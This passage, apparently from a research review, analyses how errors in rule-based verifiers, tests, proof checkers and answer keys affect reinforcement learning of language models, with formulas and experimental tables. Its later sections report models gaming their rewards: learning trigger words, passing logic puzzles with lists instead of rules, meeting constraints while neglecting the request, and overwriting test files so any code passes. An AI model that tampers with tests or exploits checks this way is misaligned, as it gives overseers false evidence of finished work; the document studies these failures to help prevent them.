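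These percentages don't measure error rates in training, because models produce some rewrites more often than others. Xin also scored each program only on the notation it is supposed to handle, so the four figures come from partly different sets of rewrites.

The program in the second row also made false positives because it accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. Xin found that it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The average over all sizes, 16.0%, doesn't show this threshold. Being off by one is a common mistake in counting problems, so a model could easily receive rewards for it.

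Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured false negatives on answers produced by a model. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 math problems four times and graded the answers with Prime Verifier, another widely used rule-based program. It rejected 226,000 responses that had an answer in the required box. Two language models regraded these responses, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and agreed with the models on all but one. The most common cause of these false negatives was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

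The 38% is the share of *rejected* responses that were correct. Later papers, including Xin's, wrongly quote it as the false-negative rate, which is the share of *correct* responses that the program rejects. The model gave about a million responses. If the other 774,000 or so were correct and accepted, the false-negative rate would be 87,000 out of 861,000, or about 10%. It would be higher if many of the others were wrong or had no boxed answer.

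Other measurements are close to this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which rule-based programs rejected 7% to 14% of correct math answers on average, while at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. On general science questions, where answers are more often phrases, the programs rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a rule-based program to grade 500 responses to competition problems. The program rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

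### Tests and proof checkers

Tests tend to err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs, because they run a program on only a few inputs. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of this. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, by a factor of 80, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. The original tests for MBPP, a similar set, accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended tests had also rejected correct programs.

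For larger software tasks, the figures measure how often an attacker can find an incorrect fix that passes the tests. On sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix, the attacker succeeded on 18.4% with a single attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. Ordinary rollouts would probably produce such fixes less often. When a language model wrote new tests to catch these incorrect fixes, 61.9% of the new tests were defective because they gave a false negative, rejecting the reference solution.

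With proof checkers, the weak point is the formal statement. An audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, cited by Xin and by Gupta and Joshi, reports 4,833 findings in five sets of Lean problems, 398 of them proved mechanically. Some statements were vacuous. For example, if a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, a policy can prove any conclusion and earn the reward without solving the intended problem. Other statements were impossible to prove, so no policy could earn the reward. Translating a model's answer into a formal statement adds more errors. In one system that does this and then tries to prove the statement, 15.5% of accepted answers were wrong.

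*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports better results on a narrower task. The policy has to find a counterexample to a false theorem, and a program written by Gemini 3.1 Pro for that theorem checks it. One of the researchers judged 177 counterexamples from trained models. Of the 101 the programs had accepted, 99 were valid, and of the 76 they had rejected, 74 were invalid. The researchers did not trace any of the four mistakes to an error in a program. It probably helps that checking a counterexample takes a calculation rather than a proof. The sample was small, though, and only one person judged it.

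### Answer keys

A verifier that compares answers perfectly still gives the wrong reward if the reference answer is wrong. Zhu and Kang (*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) examined 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset in which a model translates requests into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). BIRD's error rate is unusually high, partly because requests in everyday language are ambiguous. Gupta and Joshi report an error rate of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval.

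An answer key can also be incomplete. Zhu and Kang started with math answers that earlier researchers had labeled wrong and removed 16.4% of them because they seemed right. Some of these problems have several valid answers but only one in the key. In other cases, the grading program failed to recognize an equivalent answer. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem and acknowledge that it may have listed some wrong ones, so the true share of mislabeled answers could be somewhat lower.

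A wrong answer key causes both kinds of error, because the verifier rejects every correct answer to the question and accepts any response that matches the key.

### How random errors change the advantage

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when a verifier's errors are random, so that they depend only on whether the response is right. Let $\rho_+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho_-$ the false-negative rate. The verifier accepts a right response with probability $1-\rho_-$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho_+$. The difference between these probabilities is Youden's J:

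$$J = (1-\rho_-) - \rho_+$$

It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often.

If a share $p$ of the policy's responses to a prompt is wrong, the average reward is

$$q = (1-p)(1-\rho_-) + p\,\rho_+$$

and, because each reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. With a large group of rollouts, the expected advantages are therefore

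$$E[A \mid \text{right}] = \frac{(1-\rho_-) - q}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{\rho_+ - q}{\sigma}$$

The average $q$ cancels when the second is subtracted from the first:

$$E[A \mid \text{right}] - E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Since σ is positive, the sign of J decides whether the update favors right or wrong responses. Take a problem that the policy gets wrong 80% of the time:

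| False positives | False negatives | J | Average reward | Standard deviation | Gap in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.400 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.414 | 1.45 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.494 | 1.22 |

If 20% of responses are right, and the verifier passes 90% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones, then most rewarded responses are wrong. Right responses that pass make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the total, and wrong ones that pass make up 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. The policy still improves on average, because a right response is three times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

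The two noisy verifiers have the same J, but the one with fewer false positives gives the larger gap. This is because most responses are wrong at this stage, so false positives add more variation to the rewards than false negatives do. The order reverses once the policy gets the problem right 80% of the time, when the gap is 1.22 for the verifier with 30% false negatives and 1.45 for the one with 30% false positives. False positives are therefore the bigger concern on hard problems, and false negatives on easy ones.

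### Slower learning or a worse result?

For the simplest case, with one kind of right response and one kind of wrong response, Rad and colleagues describe how the share of wrong responses changes during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate. If J is positive, however small, $p$ keeps falling towards zero. If J is zero, $p$ stays where it is on average, and if J is negative, $p$ rises towards 1. When J is positive, training with a noisy verifier therefore reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect one, but takes longer. Rad and colleagues estimate that it takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

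This result changes if the training objective includes a penalty for moving far from a reference model, as GRPO's usually does. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the reward. A smaller J weakens that push, so final accuracy is lower, and more training steps do not make up the difference.

The analysis also assumes many rollouts per prompt and small updates, and it treats each prompt separately. In a real model, an update on one problem affects the answers to others.

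Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded each program with tests and then flipped some of the results at random. They ran each setting five times, with groups of eight rollouts and no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

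| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one, since they were still behind when training stopped.

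The two runs with a J of 0.3 also show that false positives did more harm. Rad and colleagues connect this to their analysis of the end of training, but that analysis predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. The formula for the gap explains the result better. With 87.2% of responses wrong, as at the start of training, the gap is 1.56 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. Accuracy differed by just 1.4 points, perhaps because the first verifier accepts so few responses. At the average success rate, it would reject all eight rollouts in 73% of groups, and these groups produce no update. With the second verifier, only 9% of groups would have uniform rewards.

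### Other experiments with random errors

Gupta and Joshi describe three more experiments. In the first, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on math problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that only wrong answers to those questions were rewarded. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. J is −1 on the reversed questions and 1 on the others, so it averages 0.2. The model evidently applied what it learned from the correctly rewarded majority to the other questions. With half the questions reversed, the average J is zero, and the model did not learn.

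Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Its training collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although the average J was 0.4. Cai and colleagues found a similar problem with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. After training on math with noisy rewards, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, but it stayed at 73.9% with clean rewards. The formula for J cannot predict this drop because it doesn't account for how training on math affects other abilities. Developers therefore can't assume that a noise level that is safe for one model is safe for another.

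How the errors are spread over the rollouts also matters. Plesner and colleagues trained on programming problems with unit tests. When they flipped every reward in up to 15% of groups, the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of clean training. When they flipped 10% of individual rewards, it fell 3.0 to 4.7 points below clean training, even though J was higher.

Groups with uniform rewards may explain the difference. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the training program flips all eight rewards, the rewards are still equal, so there is no update. If it flips each reward separately with 10% probability, at least one wrong answer is rewarded in $1-0.9^8$ = 57% of such groups. When only one answer is rewarded, its advantage is +2.65, so the policy makes a large update towards a wrong answer. These updates partly cancel over many groups, but they add a lot of noise.

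El Mansouri and colleagues report much larger losses from random flips, between 0.2 and 30.7 points of accuracy depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Both choices can turn slower learning into lower final accuracy. They also left out GRPO's usual clip on the size of each update, so a wrong reward could change the policy more. When they restored the clip in a short test, accuracy with noisy rewards rose by about 6 points. The losses may partly reflect this unusual setup.

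### Why Zhu and Kang found noise destructive

In most of these experiments, the wrong rewards are chosen at random. Zhu and Kang instead studied wrong answer keys, where the same mistake earns a reward every time. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B's wrong answers to 12,769 math problems and trained the same model with those answers as the key.

Suppose the answer key is wrong, and that of eight rollouts, two give the right answer, four give the wrong answer in the key, and two give some other wrong answer. The four that match the key each get an advantage of +1, and the other four, including the two right ones, get −1. The verifier accepts none of the right answers and four of the six wrong ones, so J is 0 − 4/6 = −0.67. The update makes the model's most common wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely.

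After training on wrong keys alone, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition, than after training on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, because it already tended to give the wrong answers in its keys. When Zhu and Kang gave the models several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained one.

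The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With half of the keys wrong, GRPO and several of its variants scored at least 3 points lower on MATH-500 than GRPO with correct keys. This is close to the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues lost by reversing 40% of their questions. The training methods differed, so the comparison is rough, but the two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Zhu and Kang's largest losses came from training with no correct keys.

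Overlap with the model's own mistakes cannot be the only problem, because random answer keys did even more harm. When Zhu and Kang used a random integer from 1 to 1,000 as the answer to each problem, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Almost no response matches such a key, so most groups of rollouts produce no update. But if one of 16 rollouts happens to match, it gets an advantage of +3.87. These rewards for lucky guesses may be enough to damage a model that receives hardly any others.

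Errors that people make when writing answer keys also harm training. Zhu and Kang trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters on the 600 BIRD questions, once with the original queries and once with the corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original queries. Like the wrong math keys, these errors bias the update because the reference for a question stays wrong.

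### Checking rejected answers again

Most errors by answer matchers are false negatives, so an obvious remedy is to check rejected answers again. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to do this. The rule-based program grades every response first, and TinyV checks only those the program rejects.

A second check helps most with hard problems early in training, when a single accepted answer can decide whether a group produces an update. If the policy is right 20% of the time, a perfect verifier rejects all eight rollouts in $0.8^8$ = 17% of groups. If the verifier also rejects 30% of the right answers, this share rises to $0.86^8$ = 30%. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect during training. Early on, Prime Verifier rejected every rollout for 50% of the prompts, while the language models they compared it with did so for 35%. The difference shrank later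 in training.

TinyV raised success rates by up to 10% on problems that Xu and colleagues chose because rule-based programs have trouble grading them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gain over a rule-based reward was generally 2.6 to 2.8 points, and each training step took 6% longer.

The method assumes that the second verifier rarely accepts wrong answers. Suppose that the rule-based program rejects 20% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, so J is 0.8. If the second verifier accepts four-fifths of the rejected right answers, it adds 0.16 to J but subtracts its own false-positive rate, so J improves only if that rate is below 16%. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. The calculation also assumes that errors are random, but a policy might learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that the second verifier accepts.

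### Correcting the update

Cai and colleagues instead correct the update for the verifier's known error rates. They propose two methods, and both assume that the errors are random. The backward correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde{r}$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho_+}{J}$$

With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 0.6. An accepted response then has a corrected reward of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one has −0.1/0.6 = −0.17. The average is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 over right responses and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0 over wrong ones, which are the true rewards. However, individual rewards vary more as J gets smaller. At a J of 0.1, the corrected rewards for accepted and rejected responses differ by 10.

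The forward correction avoids this division and needs only the false-negative rate. It weights an accepted response by $\rho_-$ and a rejected one by $\rho_- - 1$, which are +0.3 and −0.7 in the example. For right responses, the weights average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. For wrong responses, they average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. Training therefore shifts probability from wrong responses to right ones.

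To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues sent about a tenth of the rejected responses to TinyV. Compared with an ordinary rule-based reward, the resulting forward correction raised average accuracy on six sets of math problems by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. With eight attempts per problem, it helped two of the models and slightly hurt the other two. El Mansouri and colleagues developed a similar correction, estimating the error rates from a set of responses with known labels. Gupta and Joshi report that this correction gained up to 6.7 points on math with learned reward models.

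Cai and colleagues also tried TinyV's second check on the same tenth of the responses without correcting the update. On three of the four models, average accuracy was lower than with the rule-based reward alone. Xu and colleagues found a clear gain from TinyV, but they checked every rejected response. If TinyV checks only some of them, two responses with the same correct answer can receive different rewards, and the update treats one as better than the other.

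The gains from the corrections may not come from knowing the error rates. Both corrections only shift and rescale the original reward, and GRPO's normalization cancels any such change. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the normalization and put the corrected values directly into the update. But under their assumptions, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average, and the errors only make it smaller. The corrections can therefore help only by reducing noise in small groups or by strengthening the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Unlike ordinary GRPO, the forward correction also produces an update when every rollout fails.

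The forward correction worked about equally well when Cai and colleagues set the false-negative rate to anything from 10% to 30%, although the true rate was 20%. They present this as a sign of robustness. It may also mean that the exact rate matters little and that some of the gain comes from dropping the normalization.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on their wrong answer keys and gave it the true error rates. When half the math keys were wrong, it was no better than ordinary GRPO. On BIRD, models trained on the original queries with the forward correction were still 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected queries. A single error rate for the whole dataset does not identify which questions have a wrong key, and on those questions the update points in the wrong direction. Gupta and Joshi conclude that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that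 worked for wrong references. For the 600 BIRD questions, one researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the second agreed.

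## Which verifier errors does a model learn to exploit?

Many verifiers make systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the response, such as its format or a particular phrase. A policy can exploit false positives of this kind by learning to produce the feature that makes the verifier accept wrong answers. It can also learn to avoid a feature that makes the verifier reject right ones. It cannot learn to cause random errors, because no change in its responses makes them more likely.

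When a policy exploits a false positive, the true reward may rise but plateau below the level that training with an accurate verifier reaches. It may instead collapse during training, sometimes almost to zero.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared these outcomes by planting errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The problems came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates exercises with their answers, so the researchers could always measure the true reward. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with the GRPO variant DAPO. Each step used 64 new problems with four rollouts each. The table shows the models' accuracy on 500 other problems.

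| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
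| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did little harm to Qwen's performance, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps with random false negatives. Even an error that only delays learning can therefore substantially reduce performance when the amount of training is fixed.

Systematic false negatives did little damage, because the models learned to avoid the format that the verifier rejected and then improved as usual. They adapted even when the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that led the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both models then got better at arithmetic, though later than usual. However, a policy can't avoid false negatives if the verifier rejects all answers to one kind of question, so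 it gets no useful signal on those questions.

Training plateaued with the verifier that accepted near misses. By about step 50, the models' wrong answers had come close enough to the right ones that the verifier accepted almost all of them. Nearly every rollout then received the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from.

When the verifier rewarded the keyword "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When the keyword was "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code followed by an arbitrary number, which was almost always wrong because they could not run the code.

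The Qwen model trained on "Certainly" plateaued at 64.3% partly because it solved problems less consistently. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 90.0% of the problems, compared with 91.0% for the model trained with an accurate verifier. The "python" model solved only 4.0%. The "Certainly" plateau was a more serious loss for OLMo, which solved 82.6% of the problems with 16 attempts, compared with 96.2% when trained with an accurate verifier.

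Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Two other training algorithms gave similar results. All these experiments used the same kind of arithmetic problem.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why one keyword was so much worse than the other, the researchers asked how good the responses containing a trigger are by the true reward. They call the answer the trigger's conditional advantage:

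$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that contain the trigger, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are their advantages under a perfect verifier. Suppose two of eight responses are right, so each right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A phrase that appears in one right and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = +0.58, while a phrase that appears only in wrong responses has one of −0.58.

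The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
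| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. The model used them more because they appeared in good solutions, and then it got the full reward even when its answer was wrong. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how common they were. "Reason step by" was common at the start, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and had almost no effect.

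Egashira and colleagues explain that rare phrases of this last kind fade because the true reward does not reinforce them. This can only be part of the reason, since a response with the phrase always gets the full reward and so never has a negative advantage in training. The phrase must become rarer because responses without it gain probability faster. That is plausible here, because both models quickly got better at the sums, but it might not happen on a task where models are slow to learn to answer correctly.

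### A low error rate at the start

An audit of a verifier usually measures how often it accepts wrong answers from a fixed set. The arithmetic experiments show that this rate can be misleading. Qwen lost 3.4 points when trained with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but 85 points with one that accepted wrong answers only if they contained "python", which few did at first. Youden's J, which averages over all responses, would be higher for the second verifier before training.

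Making a verifier stricter can make the outcome worse. The researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that one version accepted only those above the right answer and the other only those below it. Both versions accepted fewer wrong answers than the original, but training went worse with them, especially for OLMo. Accepting errors on only one side probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently, while accepting them on both sides does not push it in either direction.

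The same error can also affect two models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word did no harm. But accepting near misses, which only caused a plateau in the other models, made this one collapse unless the tolerance was as small as 0.01%. It could already produce nearly right answers, and the reward no longer favored exact answers over them.

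Some false positives are hard to exploit because the model can't easily control the feature that triggers them. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, the models usually hit the range less than 30% of the time, and the error only delayed training. They exploited it more when the range was wide or close to 300 tokens, the length they tended towards anyway.

### Occasional access to a perfect verifier

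For many tasks, an accurate check exists but takes too many resources to run on every rollout. Egashira and colleagues therefore alternated between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. With the "python" error, infrequent use of the perfect verifier only slowed the collapse, and they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse.

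In most of these runs, the models still learned the trigger and used it in nearly every response, but they combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then gave every rollout the same reward, which had no effect on the update, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Outside these planted cases, verifiers often have false positives because they check only part of what the task asks for. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule that separates them, such as "a train heads east if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the model's rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. A response that only lists the eastbound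 trains passes this check without containing any rule. Some models disguised such a list as a rule by naming the individual cars of the eastbound trains.

The researchers detect these responses by renaming all the trains and cars and applying the response again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names does not. On 1,000 puzzles, they counted the responses that passed the first check and failed the second:

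| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule | Lists among the hardest 250 | Lists among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

The models that the researchers classify as trained without verifiable rewards, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, never gave a list. Helff and colleagues conclude that RLVR causes the behavior. Comparing the models supports this only moderately, because the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, GPT-5 nano alone produced about three-quarters of the lists, and two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR produced none. Comparing OLMo-3 32B with OLMo-3.1 32B is more informative, because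 the newer model was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, but the difference is only 13 lists in 1,000 puzzles.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these puzzles for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the usual check and the other by the check with renamed trains. With the usual check as the reward, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the training reward kept climbing while the score under renaming leveled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. The stricter check takes little extra computation, because it only requires running the same program on renamed data, but it works only for tasks where a correct answer stays correct when the names change.

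### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the request

Verifiable instruction following has a similar weakness. A typical prompt combines a request with a constraint that a program can test, such as including exactly five numbers in the response, but the program tests only the constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a good explanation when it received the request alone. With the five-number constraint added, it replied with little more than five digits and passed.

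The researchers trained five model configurations with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters on 95,373 prompts of this kind. On average, the share of test prompts with satisfied constraints rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. On prompts where training turned a failed constraint into a passed one, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points. The ratings come from a language model and may contain errors, but quality fell in all five configurations.

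The program made no mistakes about the constraints. To see what the reward leaves out, let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraint and $y$ the response. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the response meets the constraint, and the second is the probability of the response given the request alone. The program measures only the first. After training, the policies' responses were less likely under the reference model given the request, which is consistent with the drop in quality.

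Rewarding the second factor directly taught the policy to repeat predictable phrases. Yoon and colleagues instead set a likelihood range for each prompt. The lower end is the likelihood of a response the original model gave to the full prompt, and the upper end is the likelihood of one it gave to the request alone. A response that meets a constraint earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls within this range and nothing if it falls above. With this reward, satisfied constraints rose to 34.64% and quality stayed at 4.59. This gain in satisfied constraints is less than half the earlier one, so the first policies may have met many constraints more easily by neglecting the request.

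### When the policy can change the test

In programming tasks, a model can sometimes edit the test files and earn the reward by weakening the tests instead of solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small environment. The model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the problem file and the test file. The training reward depends on whether the edited test passes. A separate check, not used in training, compares the expression with the original problem.

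Of eight models trained directly with this reward, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the actual task, even though cheating would have earned them the same reward on every problem.

The result changed when the researchers first fine-tuned those six models on solutions written by OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Such fine-tuning is a common way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. But o4-mini had sometimes altered a test when it could not find an answer, and these solutions passed too. They made up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples. The models still almost never cheated after fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. In the final evaluation, both cheated on more than 96% of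 problems. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

The smaller models were fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, and they cheated earlier when the share was higher. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% at every share. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% at the lowest share and 45% to 52% at the other two. The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen cheating in its fine-tuning data, changed the test, while a model that discovered cheating on its own changed the problem.

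When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheating example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning. Its true reward rose to about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. The faulty reward was the same in both runs, so the difference in this model's behavior came from the demonstrations. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains on the same task, starting with demonstrations of which 10% show cheating, and also finds that the policy quickly learns to exploit the reward.

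### Cheating that fails, stops and returns

A model does not always find an effective exploit right away. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a site for interview practice. The models could overwrite the tests, but their prompts did not suggest doing so. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing all the tests earned another 3.

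In the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced the tests. Most gained nothing, because the new tests were still real checks and the model's code failed them. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models returned to writing ordinary solutions but solved few problems. After that, they replaced the tests again with ones that any program would pass, and this behavior soon dominated training. The pattern appeared in both models with all five random seeds. According to Gupta and Joshi, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating 99.9% of the time, and its accuracy on the original tests was 1.2%.

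Wu and Tang suggest that honest attempts to solve problems helped the models learn what would pass. A simpler explanation is that a few early replacements happened to check nothing. Those would have earned the full reward from the start, and training would have made them more common.

Two experiments show that the lack of reward for honest solutions contributed to the cheating. When the researchers replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini solved enough of them that it never went back to cheating, while Llama solved fewer and still went back to it. The researchers also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Both models went back to cheating sooner when the limit was lower. Since the problems stayed the same, the earlier return to cheating must come from the reduced reward for correct solutions.

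### Leaky tests that did little harm

Incomplete tests also accept wrong programs when the policy has no access to the tests. To measure the effect of such tests, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixed hypotheses and analyses in advance and then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems from MBPP. The reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, in one condition and from a larger set, about 105 per problem, in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps.

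The average training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On 292 other problems, graded with the larger sets of tests, the two conditions differed by only 0.20 points, and Zhang's statistical upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points. The training reward was higher mostly because the original tests were easier. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger sets of tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. Zhang also found that the untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs, so training seems to have preserved existing mistakes instead of creating new ones.

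The wrong programs had no common trick that the policy could learn. In the largest set of repeated errors on a single problem, all 55 wrong programs were different. When right and wrong programs for a problem both passed, they got the same reward, so the update did not favor either. But in 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the larger tests, so the update favored only wrong programs. These updates did not make the errors more common over 400 steps, or in a continuation to 800.

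The 0.20 points are less reassuring than they look, because neither condition taught the model much. Accuracy on the new MBPP problems rose by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so there was little improvement for the faulty tests to reduce. The original tests were also less faulty than the 15% implies, because only about half of the programs that fail the larger tests are actually wrong. The error rate did not grow in two other small models either, staying flat in one and falling slightly in the other. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

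### Errors shared across prompts

The leaky tests made different mistakes on different problems, while altering a test file works on every problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proposes this difference as one reason some studies find that training only preserves a model's errors and others find that it amplifies them.

In theory, preservation is the default. If training reaches the best policy for a reward $r$ with a penalty β for moving away from the reference model, that policy is

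$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

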